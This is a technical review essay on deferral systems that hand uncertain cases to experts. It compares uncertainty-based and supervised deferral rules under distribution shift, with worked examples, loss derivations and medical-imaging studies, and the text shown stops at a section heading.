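# Uncertainty estimates and supervised deferral models under distribution shift

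## Deferral and distribution shift

In a deferral system, a machine-learning model answers some cases and defers the rest to an expert. The expert can be a person or another model, and either can be wrong. In medicine, the purpose of deferral is safety. For example, an ophthalmologist may read the retinal photographs on which a screening model is likely to err. In a cascade, a cheap model defers to a larger, more expensive one, mostly to reduce computing costs.

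A deferral rule decides whether the model or the expert answers each input. An uncertainty-based rule defers to the expert when the model's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In supervised deferral, developers train the rule using labels or a loss function that reflects where the model errs or where the expert does better. Developers tune both kinds of rule on data that resemble the training data. After deployment, hospitals replace scanners, patient populations change, and new diseases appear, so the incoming cases no longer follow the distribution the system learned from, a change called distribution shift. Inputs from the new distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs from the original one are called in-distribution.

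Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, hypothesise that uncertainty-based deferral is more robust than supervised deferral on OOD inputs. They argue that uncertainty methods are designed to estimate uncertainty, whereas a supervised rule learns when to defer from patterns specific to its training domain. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since the uncertainty estimate also comes from a model fitted to the training data. How far the hypothesis holds depends on the kind of shift and on how one defines robustness.

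### The optimal rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, take the model and the expert as fixed and ask which deferral rule is best. They charge a cost c for every deferral and define the risk of a rule as

risk = P(case kept, model wrong) + P(case deferred, expert wrong) + c × P(case deferred).

The deferral cost c is measured in errors, so at c = 0.1, ten deferrals count as much as one wrong answer. In practice, it is more common to have a limit on deferrals than a known value of c. For example, a clinic may be able to review at most 20% of its images. Under mild conditions, for any cap on the deferral rate, some value of c gives the same optimal rule.

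The best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. Let m(x) be the probability that the model's answer to input x is right, and e(x) the probability that the expert's answer is right. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − m(x). Deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − e(x) + c. The risk is the average of these losses over all cases, so a rule that picks the smaller loss each time also minimises the total. It defers exactly when

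e(x) − m(x) > c.

The model should defer when the expert's probability of being right exceeds its own by more than c, the cost of deferring. Suppose c = 0.1. If the model is right with probability 0.70 and the expert with probability 0.95, the gap is 0.25, so the case should go to the expert. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.60, the gap is only 0.05, so the model should keep the case, even though it is less likely to be right than in the first example.

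Nobody knows m(x) and e(x) exactly, so every practical rule approximates this one. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that a wrong decision increases the expected loss by the distance between the gap and c. With c = 0.1, keeping a case whose gap is 0.12 adds only 0.02 to the expected loss, while keeping one whose gap is 0.60 adds 0.50. A shift therefore does serious damage when it makes a rule decide wrongly on cases whose gap is far from c.

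If the expert is always right, e(x) = 1 and the condition becomes m(x) < 1 − c, which depends only on the model's confidence. This is Chow's rule, after C. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970. At c = 0.2, the model keeps a case when its answer is right with probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A score can therefore be quite inaccurate as a probability and still support perfect decisions, provided that it puts each case on the correct side of the threshold. Thresholding uncertainty attempts to follow Chow's rule with an estimate in place of m(x). Real experts make errors, and whether the model's confidence is then still enough depends on how those errors are spread over the cases.

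### Counting errors

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a deferral rule sends 200 cases, including 70 of those errors, to an expert. The deferral rate is 20%, and coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, is 80%. The selective error, the model's error rate on the cases it keeps, is 30/800, or 3.75%. The expert gets 5% of the deferred cases wrong, which adds 10 errors. The system error, which counts the model's errors on kept cases and the expert's errors on deferred cases, is 40/1,000, or 4%, compared with 10% without deferral.

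Deferring 200 cases at random would catch about 20 errors and leave the selective error at 10%. If the 200 deferred cases included every error, the selective error would fall to zero and the system error to 1%.

Selective error does not count the expert's errors, so it can be misleading. If the expert errs on 40% of the deferred cases instead of 5%, the selective error is still 3.75%, but the system makes 30 + 80 = 110 errors, more than it would make without deferral. The break-even point is an expert error rate of 35%, the model's own error rate on those 200 cases. Even with an expert who errs on only 5%, deferral saves 60 errors over 200 hand-overs, or 0.3 errors per hand-over, so at a cost c above 0.3 this much deferral is worse than none.

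A single deferral rate gives only one point of comparison, so researchers usually plot a deferral curve, which shows performance against the deferral rate as the threshold or the cost varies. The performance measure differs between studies. Jitkrittum and colleagues plot accuracy over all cases, including those the expert answers. Wundram and Baumgartner plot balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, only on the images that are not deferred. This second kind of curve can show whether a rule defers the cases the model gets wrong, but not whether the expert then answers them correctly.

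Ranking quality is a narrower measure of how well an uncertainty score places the model's errors above its correct answers. It is commonly measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking differs from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would ruin calibration and move the right threshold, but it would not change the order of the cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) finds that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

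### Four kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes which inputs a model receives but not the correct label for a given input. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a brain-tumour model trained on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans and then used clinically on 1.5-tesla machines. The relation between input and label still holds in principle, but the model has learned it only where it had training data. Castro and colleagues stress that its performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from that data.

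Such a shift may be hard to detect from the model's outputs. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tried to detect changes of mammography scanner from batches of 250 exams. Comparing the distribution of the model's predicted probabilities with a reference set detected only 25% of the changes. Comparing image features from a neural network detected at least 80%, except when the network had random weights. This suggests that uncertainty scores computed from predicted probabilities could also miss such shifts, though the missed changes may not have reduced the model's accuracy.

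The second kind, called label shift or prevalence shift, changes the class proportions, P(y), while the images within each class look the same as before. For example, a glaucoma model might be trained on a set in which half the patients had the disease, then used to screen a population in which 3% do. If the model gives an image a 0.8 probability of glaucoma, the odds are 4 to 1 at the training prevalence. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 3/97 for the new population, which lowers the probability to about 0.11. The model's confidence is still 0.8, so under Chow's rule with c = 0.25 it would keep the case, even though its answer is now probably wrong. Developers can cause this shift themselves, since Castro and colleagues list class re-balancing during training among its causes.

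The third kind is concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes. *CheXstray* (2022) mentions a model that predicts the mortality of COVID patients from chest radiographs. As treatments advance, a radiograph that once pointed to a likely death may no longer do so. This is the hardest case for any deferral rule that uses only the input. If the distribution of radiographs stays the same, so does the distribution of every score computed from them. The rule then defers the same share of cases as before, and errors rise without any change in the inputs, scores or deferral rate.

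Finally, new classes can appear. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, separate these new-class shifts from shifts in which every image still belongs to a training category. A medical example is a new disease in a pandemic, which *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies as covariate shift. The distinction matters for deferral because the model may still be right after a change of scanner, but any label it gives a disease it wasn't trained to label is wrong, so only deferral can help.

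In practice, these shifts occur together and often gradually. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. The change over time adds one missed case and seven false alarms per 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis. The COVID-19 pandemic caused a more abrupt shift. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, hospitals had to deactivate a widely used sepsis alert because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics.

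The expert's accuracy can also change, and the optimal rule depends on it as much as on the model's. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small and a large image classifier on data with 500 images for some classes and only 50 for others, then tested both on data with equal class proportions. The large model, which served as the expert, handled the rare classes better than the small one, so the gap e(x) − m(x) varied across classes. Human experts can also become less accurate. For example, a radiologist may misread a new disease they have never seen.

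### Three meanings of graceful degradation

The claim that one method "degrades more gracefully" than another can mean that its score still ranks errors above correct answers, that the threshold chosen before the shift still gives the intended deferral rate, or that system error rises slowly. Even simple numerical examples show that a method can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, suppose a shift raises the model's errors from 100 to 400 without making the ranking worse. Uncertainty scores are distributed as before among the errors and among the correct answers, so the old threshold still catches 70% of the errors and defers about 14% of the correct answers. The table shows the result, along with the result for a clinic that has a perfect ranking of the errors but can review at most 200 cases. The expert errs on 5% of deferred cases throughout.

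| Situation | Model errors | Cases deferred | Errors caught | Selective error | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 100 | 200 | 70 | 3.75% | 4.0% |
| After, old threshold, ranking unchanged | 400 | 367 | 280 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| After, at most 200 deferrals, perfect ranking | 400 | 200 | 200 | 25.0% | 21.0% |

With the old threshold, ranking passes its test completely, but the deferral rate nearly doubles and system error more than triples. Whether the extra deferrals are a fault is debatable, since they keep system error from rising above 13.8%. An expert with time to spare might welcome them, but a clinic with staff for 200 cases cannot handle 367. If the expert's error rate also rose, to 20%, the system error in the second row would be about 19%.

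Experiments also show that uncertainty estimates can keep ranking answers well while accuracy falls. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct stays almost constant as the researchers corrupt photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, while the model's accuracy falls below 25%. The paper takes this as a sign that uncertainty estimates are trustworthy under shift, which is a fair reading for ranking. But a system that answers on most of those images instead of deferring will be wrong on most of them, however well it ranks them.

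*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a weaker version of the pattern for models that outline structures in images pixel by pixel. Under strong noise and blur, the Dice score (the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect) drops from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC of the uncertainty drops only from 0.765 to 0.655. Deferral still removes few of the errors, because most pixels are wrong and the uncertainty score is not accurate enough to pick out the remaining correct ones.

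A training method can also improve ranking while making the classifier worse. Jaeger and colleagues observe that this happens when the method adds easily detected errors, which raise AUROC. AUROC was misleading in one of their comparisons on unshifted CIFAR-100 images. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to predict the probability of the true class, had the better AUROC. A simple baseline that averages the model's output probabilities over several randomised runs had the lower selective error, 6.7% against 7.3% on average over all thresholds, because its classifier made fewer errors to begin with. When deferral methods also train different classifiers, it is therefore unclear how much of the difference between them comes from ranking and how much from the classifier. A shift can add to this ambiguity, since one classifier may withstand the shift better than the other.

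Setting the threshold can also be a problem. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to retinal photographs, accuracy on the kept images still rose with the deferral rate, as it should, for only two methods. One was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights. They judged tuning a threshold impractical for this network because its uncertainty values were so small that finer steps would have fallen in the fourth or fifth decimal place. They also varied the threshold anew on the noisy images, so their curves show how the scores rank those images, but not what deferral rate a threshold from the clean images would have produced.

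## Deferral by uncertainty and deferral by supervised training

Uncertainty-based and supervised deferral overlap, because uncertainty scores come from models trained on labels, and some supervised rules take uncertainty scores as inputs.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

The simplest score uses the probabilities that a classifier already produces. Its last layer gives one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive values that sum to 1:

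p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The largest of these values is the model's confidence, which Jitkrittum and colleagues use as their baseline score. Wundram and Baumgartner have two classes and define uncertainty as 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|, where s is the softmax probability of glaucoma. An image with s = 0.9 or s = 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with s = 0.55 has an uncertainty of 0.9. A common alternative is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p(i) log p(i). Entropy and confidence rank cases in the same order when there are two classes, but may not when there are three. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04.

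Softmax confidence needs only one run of one model, but it is sensitive to rounding. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so the score cannot rank those cases. For one of their models on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Rounding may therefore be part of the reason a softmax baseline performs poorly.

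Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and Bayesian neural networks produce several softmax outputs for the same input and measure how much those outputs differ. Wundram and Baumgartner built all four on the same type of network and drew ten outputs per image.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random seeds. Each network processes the input once. This option takes the most compute to train, since ten outputs require ten complete training runs.

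Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same input through the network several times, with different units switched off each time. Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout at a rate of 20%, and only after the final pooling layer, so their ten runs differed only in the last step, after the network had extracted the image's features.

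SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that gradient descent passes through during training, using their mean and an approximation of their covariance. Each draw from this Gaussian is a complete set of weights for a slightly different network. A Bayesian neural network also draws its weights from a Gaussian, but it learns that distribution directly during training.

For all four methods, Wundram and Baumgartner use the variance of the ten softmax outputs as the uncertainty. This variance cannot exceed 0.25. It is 0.16 if five outputs are 0.1 and five are 0.9, but only 0.0001 if the outputs typically differ from their mean by 0.01. Small disagreements therefore give very small scores, which probably explains the tiny uncertainties from their Bayesian network.

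### Noisy labels and missing data

If all ten outputs for an image are 0.5, their variance is zero, so a variance-based rule does not defer the image, even though the model's prediction is no better than a coin toss. A rule based on softmax confidence would defer the same image first.

The two scores disagree because uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, competent doctors label some ambiguous images differently, and collecting more such images doesn't make them clearer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the model's weights. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, associate it with the distribution of the model's parameter values and note that ensembles capture it well. If ten networks all output 0.5, this indicates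 that the case is ambiguous, while outputs split between 0.1 and 0.9 indicate that the training data was compatible with conflicting answers.

With several outputs for one input, a standard formula separates the two sources:

entropy of the average output = average entropy of the outputs + mutual information.

The average entropy measures noise, and the mutual information measures disagreement between the outputs. In both examples the average output is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. When all ten outputs are 0.5, all of this entropy is noise. When the outputs are split, 0.325 of it is noise and 0.368 is disagreement.

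Jaeger and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to test whether epistemic uncertainty detects errors better than aleatoric uncertainty on shifted images, as one would expect because the model lacks data there. Mutual information, the epistemic measure, did not do better than average entropy, the aleatoric measure. On unshifted images, average entropy generally did better, as expected. They conclude that the two types of uncertainty are not distinguishable in practice. They tested only dropout, so a full ensemble might still separate them better.

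The source of a model's uncertainty matters for deferral because it affects what the expert can add. If an image is too blurred to diagnose, an expert reading the same image may also have to guess, but if the model is uncertain because it never trained on similar images, an expert with different experience may find the image easy to diagnose.

### Semantic entropy

Language models need a different score because one answer can be worded in many ways. A model may assign most of its probability to one answer but spread it across several wordings, so probabilities over strings of text mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about the meaning alone.

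Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the calculation. The developer samples N answers to the same question, typically ten, with the model's randomness setting above zero. A second language model then checks whether the answers imply one another. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and adds each to a matching group, or starts a new group if none matches. If group k contains n_k answers, the semantic entropy is

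H = −Σ (n_k/N) × log(n_k/N).

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

H would be 0 if all ten answers meant Canberra, however they were worded, and log 10, or 2.30, if each named a different city. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would defer the question in the original example. It would not defer if all ten answers meant Sydney, because H would be 0 even though the answers were wrong.

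This version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. Its main drawback is the extra computation, which Kossen and colleagues put at five to ten times that of generating a single answer. This is a problem in a cascade, which is meant to save computation.

### Training with an option to defer

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the learning-to-defer problem, in which the cost function includes the expert's decisions. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag then proposed a loss that many later methods extend. They add a "defer" output to a classifier with K classes, so the softmax distributes probability over K + 1 options. The system defers when "defer" has the highest probability. This is a one-stage method because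 it trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

Each training example consists of an input, its correct label and the expert's answer. The loss is

loss = −log p(correct label) − [expert right] × log p(defer),

where [expert right] is 1 if the expert's answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The term with the correct label is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use. When the expert is wrong, it is the only term left, and raising the probability of the correct label leaves less for "defer". When the expert is right, the other term pulls probability towards "defer", and the two terms compete.

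Mozannar and Sontag derive the outputs that minimise the average loss for a given input. Let m be the probability of the most likely label and e the probability that the expert is right. At the minimum,

p(most likely label) = m / (1 + e) and p(defer) = e / (1 + e).

Suppose the two labels have probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, and the expert is right with probability 0.95. The outputs are 0.36 and 0.15 for the labels and 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers. If the label probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 instead, the outputs are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49, and the system does not defer. The "defer" output is the same in both cases because it depends only on the expert's accuracy. The system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. This is the optimal rule when deferring carries no penalty, and a loss that leads to it is called consistent. The result assumes a model flexible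 enough to minimize the loss, and it applies to the training distribution.

One-stage training can also change which cases the classifier learns to solve. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. A linear classifier can separate the classes well in the smaller group but not in the larger one, which the expert handles perfectly. A classifier trained without regard to the expert tries to fit both groups and is likely to fit neither. With one-stage training, it can fit the smaller group and defer the larger. Mozannar and Sontag encourage this by multiplying the label term by a weight α on the examples that the expert gets right. Lowering α makes those examples count less, so the classifier concentrates on the ones the expert gets wrong. An uncertainty-based rule does not change the classifier, so it cannot make it specialise in this way.

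The competition between the two terms has a drawback. On an example that the expert gets right, the loss is lowest when the correct label and "defer" each have a probability of 0.5. It is then still 1.39, although either choice alone would give a correct answer. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, study a family of losses that avoids this. The logarithmic version is

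loss = −k × log p(correct label) − (1 − k) × log[p(correct label) + p(defer)],

where k is the cost of deferring that example. In the basic setting, k is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right. When the expert is wrong, only a higher probability for the correct label reduces the loss. When the expert is right, the loss falls to zero as long as the correct label and "defer" together have all the probability, however they divide it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove that if some model in the chosen family would make the whole system error-free, minimising this loss finds an error-free system. The 2020 loss lacks that guarantee.

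Many datasets contain no expert answers. Wundram and Baumgartner use the logarithmic loss with the same constant for every image, so the loss does not depend on a particular expert. They describe the constant as the cost of not deferring, but it takes the place of k, which is the cost of deferring. Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove consistency for the logarithmic version only when k is the expert's error, and a constant can lead to wrong decisions. For an image with two equally likely labels and k = 0.4, deferring costs 0.4 and keeping the image costs 0.5 errors on average, so the system should defer. But the outputs that minimise the loss are 0.4 for each label and 0.2 for "defer", so the system keeps the image. Another loss in the same family, which uses no logarithms, is consistent for any cost.

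*Deep Gamblers* (2019) also adds an output for abstaining, but starts from betting and involves no expert. The network divides a stake of 1 between the labels and a reserve. A bet on the correct label pays o times the amount, the reserve keeps its value, and all other bets lose. The loss is the negative logarithm of what the gambler has left:

loss = −log[o × p(correct label) + p(reserve)].

With o = 1.25, a gambler who gives one label a probability of 0.9 should bet half the stake on it and hold the other half in reserve. At a probability of 0.8 or below, the gambler should keep everything. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule that accepts the model's answer when o times the highest label probability exceeds the reserve. One can also set a threshold on the reserve, as with any uncertainty estimate.

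### Rules fitted to a finished model

Other supervised methods train the classifier before fitting the deferral rule. Liu and colleagues begin with an ensemble of 50 networks. They then feed its 50 probabilities and two entropies to a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which outputs either a diagnosis or "defer".

One of its inputs, the diagnostic entropy, depends only on how the networks vote. If 35 of the 50 networks vote for the disease and 15 against, it is 0.61. If all 50 vote for the disease, it is zero, even if each network's probability of disease is barely above 0.5. The other input, the ensemble entropy, sums −P log P over the networks, where P is each network's probability of disease. As printed, the sum leaves out the probability of no disease, so a network with P = 0.9 contributes 0.09 and one with P = 0.1 contributes 0.23, although both are equally confident.

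Liu and colleagues train the second network with Mozannar and Sontag's loss, but treat the expert as always right and use a constant weight to control how often the system defers. They report that lowering the weight, for example from 1.31 to 1.23, increases deferral. In the formula they print, the weight multiplies the "defer" term, so lowering it should reduce deferral, and a system that minimised the loss would defer every patient at any weight above 1. The reported behaviour makes sense if the weight instead multiplies the label term, as α does in Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The system then defers when the most likely diagnosis has a probability below 1/α, which is 0.76 for α = 1.31 and 0.81 for α = 1.23.

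Jitkrittum and colleagues run the finished model and the expert on a held-out set with known labels and compute a target for each case:

target = [expert right] − [model right].

The target is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. A small network g learns to predict the target from the model's output probabilities by minimising the squared error. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average target, which is the gap e(x) − m(x) from the optimal rule. The system defers when g exceeds the cost c, so changing c adjusts the deferral rate without retraining. However, g receives only the model's probabilities, not the image. Two very different images with the same probabilities therefore get the same decision, even if the expert is good at one and poor at the other.

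They also try two other targets. The first is the probability that the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability that the model gives to it. The second is the expert's confidence; the rule subtracts the model's confidence from it and compares the result with c. This second target requires running the expert on the held-out set but doesn't require the correct labels.

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) introduce ConfidNet, which estimates confidence without modelling an expert. Softmax confidence can be high even when the model is wrong, because it is by definition the largest class probability. They propose using the probability that the model gives to the true class instead. For example, if a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second class is correct, its softmax confidence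 is 0.6 but its true-class probability is 0.3. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the answer is right, and one below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong. Between these values, either is possible.

The true class is unknown at deployment, so ConfidNet predicts the probability that the classifier assigns to it. Corbière and colleagues freeze the classifier and add five new layers that take its internal features as input. They train these layers on the labelled training set to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual true-class probability. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the feature layers for the confidence prediction, so the classifier's answers stay the same.

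A correctness probe similarly predicts whether a language model's answer is right. Kossen and colleagues, who call it an accuracy probe, have the model answer questions with known answers. For each question, they store the model's internal activations at one layer and one token, and record whether the answer was right. They judge short answers by word overlap with the reference answer and have GPT-4 compare longer ones with the reference. The probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability that the answer is right. If the activations come from the last token of the question, the system can defer before the model writes anything.

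### Hard cases

Deferral by uncertainty and deferral by supervised training can both use a threshold, so thresholding does not distinguish them. Jaeger and colleagues define failure detection as filtering out every case whose confidence score falls below a threshold, however that score was produced. Their definition covers softmax confidence, dropout, ConfidNet and the reserve in *Deep Gamblers*.

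Supervised training doesn't distinguish the two kinds of deferral either, since it also produces softmax confidence. Cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs match the true label probabilities in the training distribution. The confidence of a well-fitted classifier is therefore a supervised estimate of m(x), the probability that its answer is right.

In theory, the supervised rule and the uncertainty-based rule become the same when the loss ignores whether the expert is right. If one replaces [expert right] in Mozannar and Sontag's loss with a constant weight w, the "defer" output at the minimum is w / (1 + w) for every input. The system then defers whenever the most likely label has a probability below w. This confidence threshold is Chow's rule with w = 1 − c. Any difference between the two rules in an experiment must then come from something else, such as limited data, imperfect optimisation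 or the different classifiers that the two training procedures produce.

Liu and colleagues combine both families by using uncertainty as an input to a supervised rule. When diagnosing heart attacks from hospital discharge notes, their method deferred 38% of patients to reach an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.88 on the patients it kept. A supervised rule without the uncertainty inputs needed to defer 55%, but it used a single network with a "defer" output, while their method used an ensemble of 50. Thresholding the ensemble's diagnostic entropy did almost as well as the full method, deferring 51% of patients rather than 49% to reach an F1 score of 0.90. In this task, most of the benefit seems to have come from the ensemble.

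The second network was more useful when Liu and colleagues predicted other illnesses from structured records. The 50 networks voted unanimously on 86% of patients, so a threshold on diagnostic entropy could defer at most 14%, and its F1 score peaked at 0.73. The full method reached 0.82 by deferring 49%. Its second network could still use the probabilities behind the unanimous votes. A threshold on the average probability might have used those probabilities too, so the result shows a weakness of counting votes more than an advantage of supervised deferral.

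A semantic entropy probe is a classifier trained to predict uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues sample ten answers for each training question, compute the semantic entropy, and split the questions into a high and a low group at the value that makes the entropies within each group most alike. They then train a logistic regression on the activations to predict the group. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the trained probe can be used without repeated sampling. The correctness probe is the same kind of classifier with the same inputs and differs only in its labels.

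These cases suggest that the two families differ in what the deferral score is trained to predict, what data it needs beyond the model's training data, and whether it accounts for the expert.

| Deferral score | Training target | Additional data | Expert modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ensemble, dropout, SWAG, Bayesian network | Correct labels | None | No |
| Semantic entropy | None | None | No |
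| Semantic entropy probe | High or low semantic entropy | Questions without answers | No |
| Correctness probe | Answer right or wrong | Questions with answers | No |
| ConfidNet | Probability of the true class | None | No |
| *Deep Gamblers* | Correct labels, with a reserve | None | No |
| One-stage loss, constant cost | Correct labels, with a fixed cost of deferring | None | No |
| One-stage loss, expert's answers | Correct labels and the expert's correctness | Expert's answers | Yes |
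| Rule fitted to "expert right, model wrong" | Difference in correctness | Held-out labels and expert's answers | Yes |

Experiments often change several of these at once. When Jitkrittum and colleagues compare softmax confidence with their fitted rules, the rules have a different target, a held-out dataset and information about the expert, any of which could explain an advantage over softmax confidence.

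Wundram and Baumgartner compare supervised and uncertainty-based deferral without modelling the expert in either, so their comparison cannot show what modelling the expert would add. It also varies the classifier along with the deferral rule. The supervised methods fix the deferral cost during training, so each point on the deferral curve requires a new model, and they trained ten models per method. For each uncertainty-based method, they lowered the threshold in 200 steps without retraining. A dip in a supervised curve may therefore come from one model being a worse classifier rather than from worse deferral decisions.

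Kossen and colleagues' comparison of the two probes comes closest to isolating the effect of the training target, because both probes are of the same type and use the same activations from the same language model.

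## Why a supervised deferral rule may fail on shifted inputs

A supervised deferral rule may fail on shifted inputs for three reasons. Its guarantees hold only for the training distribution. It learns from few errors and noisy labels, so it may fit patterns that do not carry over to new data. And it depends on both the expert's accuracy and the model's, so more can change after deployment. Each of these claims is largely true, but the first two also apply, at least in part, to uncertainty estimates.

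### Guarantees for the training distribution

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a bound for the rule that estimates the gap e(x) − m(x) from the target [expert right] − [model right]. Call the true gap g*, and let ĝ be the function that developers fit to n held-out cases. They choose ĝ from a family of functions, such as neural networks of a given size, and g̃ is the member of that family closest to g*. The excess risk is the rule's risk minus that of the optimal rule. With probability at least 1 − δ,

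excess risk ≤ 2 × √(approximation error + estimation error).

The approximation error is the average of (g̃(x) − g*(x))² over all inputs. This error remains even with the best function in the family, so more data cannot reduce it. In the experiments, the fitted function receives only the model's output probabilities, so anything about the expert that these probabilities do not reflect adds to the error.

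The estimation error comes from choosing ĝ with limited data. One part grows with √(log N / n), where the covering number N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole family to a given accuracy. More flexible families have a larger N. (As printed, the lemma has no penalty for choosing a very coarse accuracy, which would make this part zero. Bounds of this type normally include one.) The other part, of order √(log(1/δ) / n), allows for an unlucky held-out sample. Because of the outer square root, halving the bound takes 16 times as many cases, even if the approximation error is negligible.

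If the rule decides a case wrongly, c must lie between ĝ(x) and g*(x), so the mistake adds at most the distance between them to the expected loss. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, which training on squared error reduces. But training reduces that average over the training distribution, where rare inputs hardly count, so the bound need not hold on a distribution where those inputs are common.

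Suppose ĝ is exact for 99% of training inputs and off by 0.8 for the other 1%. Wrong decisions then add at most 0.008 errors per case. If a covariate shift makes the rare kind of input half of all cases, this limit rises to 0.4 errors per case, even though ĝ, m and e are the same for every input. If a shift makes each input at most w times as common, the excess risk grows by at most a factor of w, which is 50 in this example. If the shift introduces inputs that never occur in the training distribution, no finite w exists, and a larger held-out set from that distribution would not help.

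This limit applies beyond deferral. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, reviews theoretical results on learning under shift and concludes that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts needs either assumptions about the structure of the problem or the option not to act on some inputs. A deferral system has that option, but benefits from it only if the rule defers inputs unlike the training data. A squared error measured on in-distribution cases does not reward this.

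Even without a guarantee, a fitted deferral rule may extrapolate well to shifted inputs, especially if it relies on features that cause errors everywhere, such as blur. Whether it does depends on what it learned from the training cases.

### Few errors and noisy targets

Suppose the model is right on 90% of held-out cases and the expert on 95%, independently of each other. The target [expert right] − [model right] is then 0 for 86% of cases, 1 for 9.5% and −1 for 4.5%. Its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.37, so a single case gives almost no information about the gap in accuracy between expert and model. To estimate that gap for one group of similar images with a standard error of 0.01, developers would need about 1,375 labelled images from the group. They will often have far fewer per group if the rule must distinguish many groups.

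The problem is worse if the rule learns from the same examples as the classifier. If the classifier gets 99.5% of its training examples right, the rule has only five errors per thousand examples to learn from. This is a reason to train the rule on held-out data, or to use a graded target such as ConfidNet's true-class probability, which also carries information about correct answers.

Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a fitted deferral rule overfitted severely even without a shift. Their cascade used a small general image classifier as the model and, as the expert, a larger network specialised in dogs and trained on all the dog images in ImageNet and 8% of the others. The deferral rule's network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, but the rule still did much better on its training images than on test images.

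They attribute this to the specialist having also trained on some non-dog images, which made it hard to predict where it would beat the general model. When the specialist trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog images, the pattern was simpler, and fitted rules did better than softmax confidence by deferring mainly dog images. Supervised deferral can therefore work well when the performance gap between the two models follows a simple pattern, but it is unreliable when that pattern is weak relative to the noise.

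Shortcuts are harder to detect than overfitting. An overfitted rule relies on coincidences in its training sample, so developers can detect the problem before deployment by testing the rule on fresh data from the same distribution. A shortcut does predict errors in the training distribution, so it also works on held-out data from that distribution, and developers can detect it only with shifted data. Wundram and Baumgartner report a shortcut in their glaucoma study.

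### What binary deferral labels leave out

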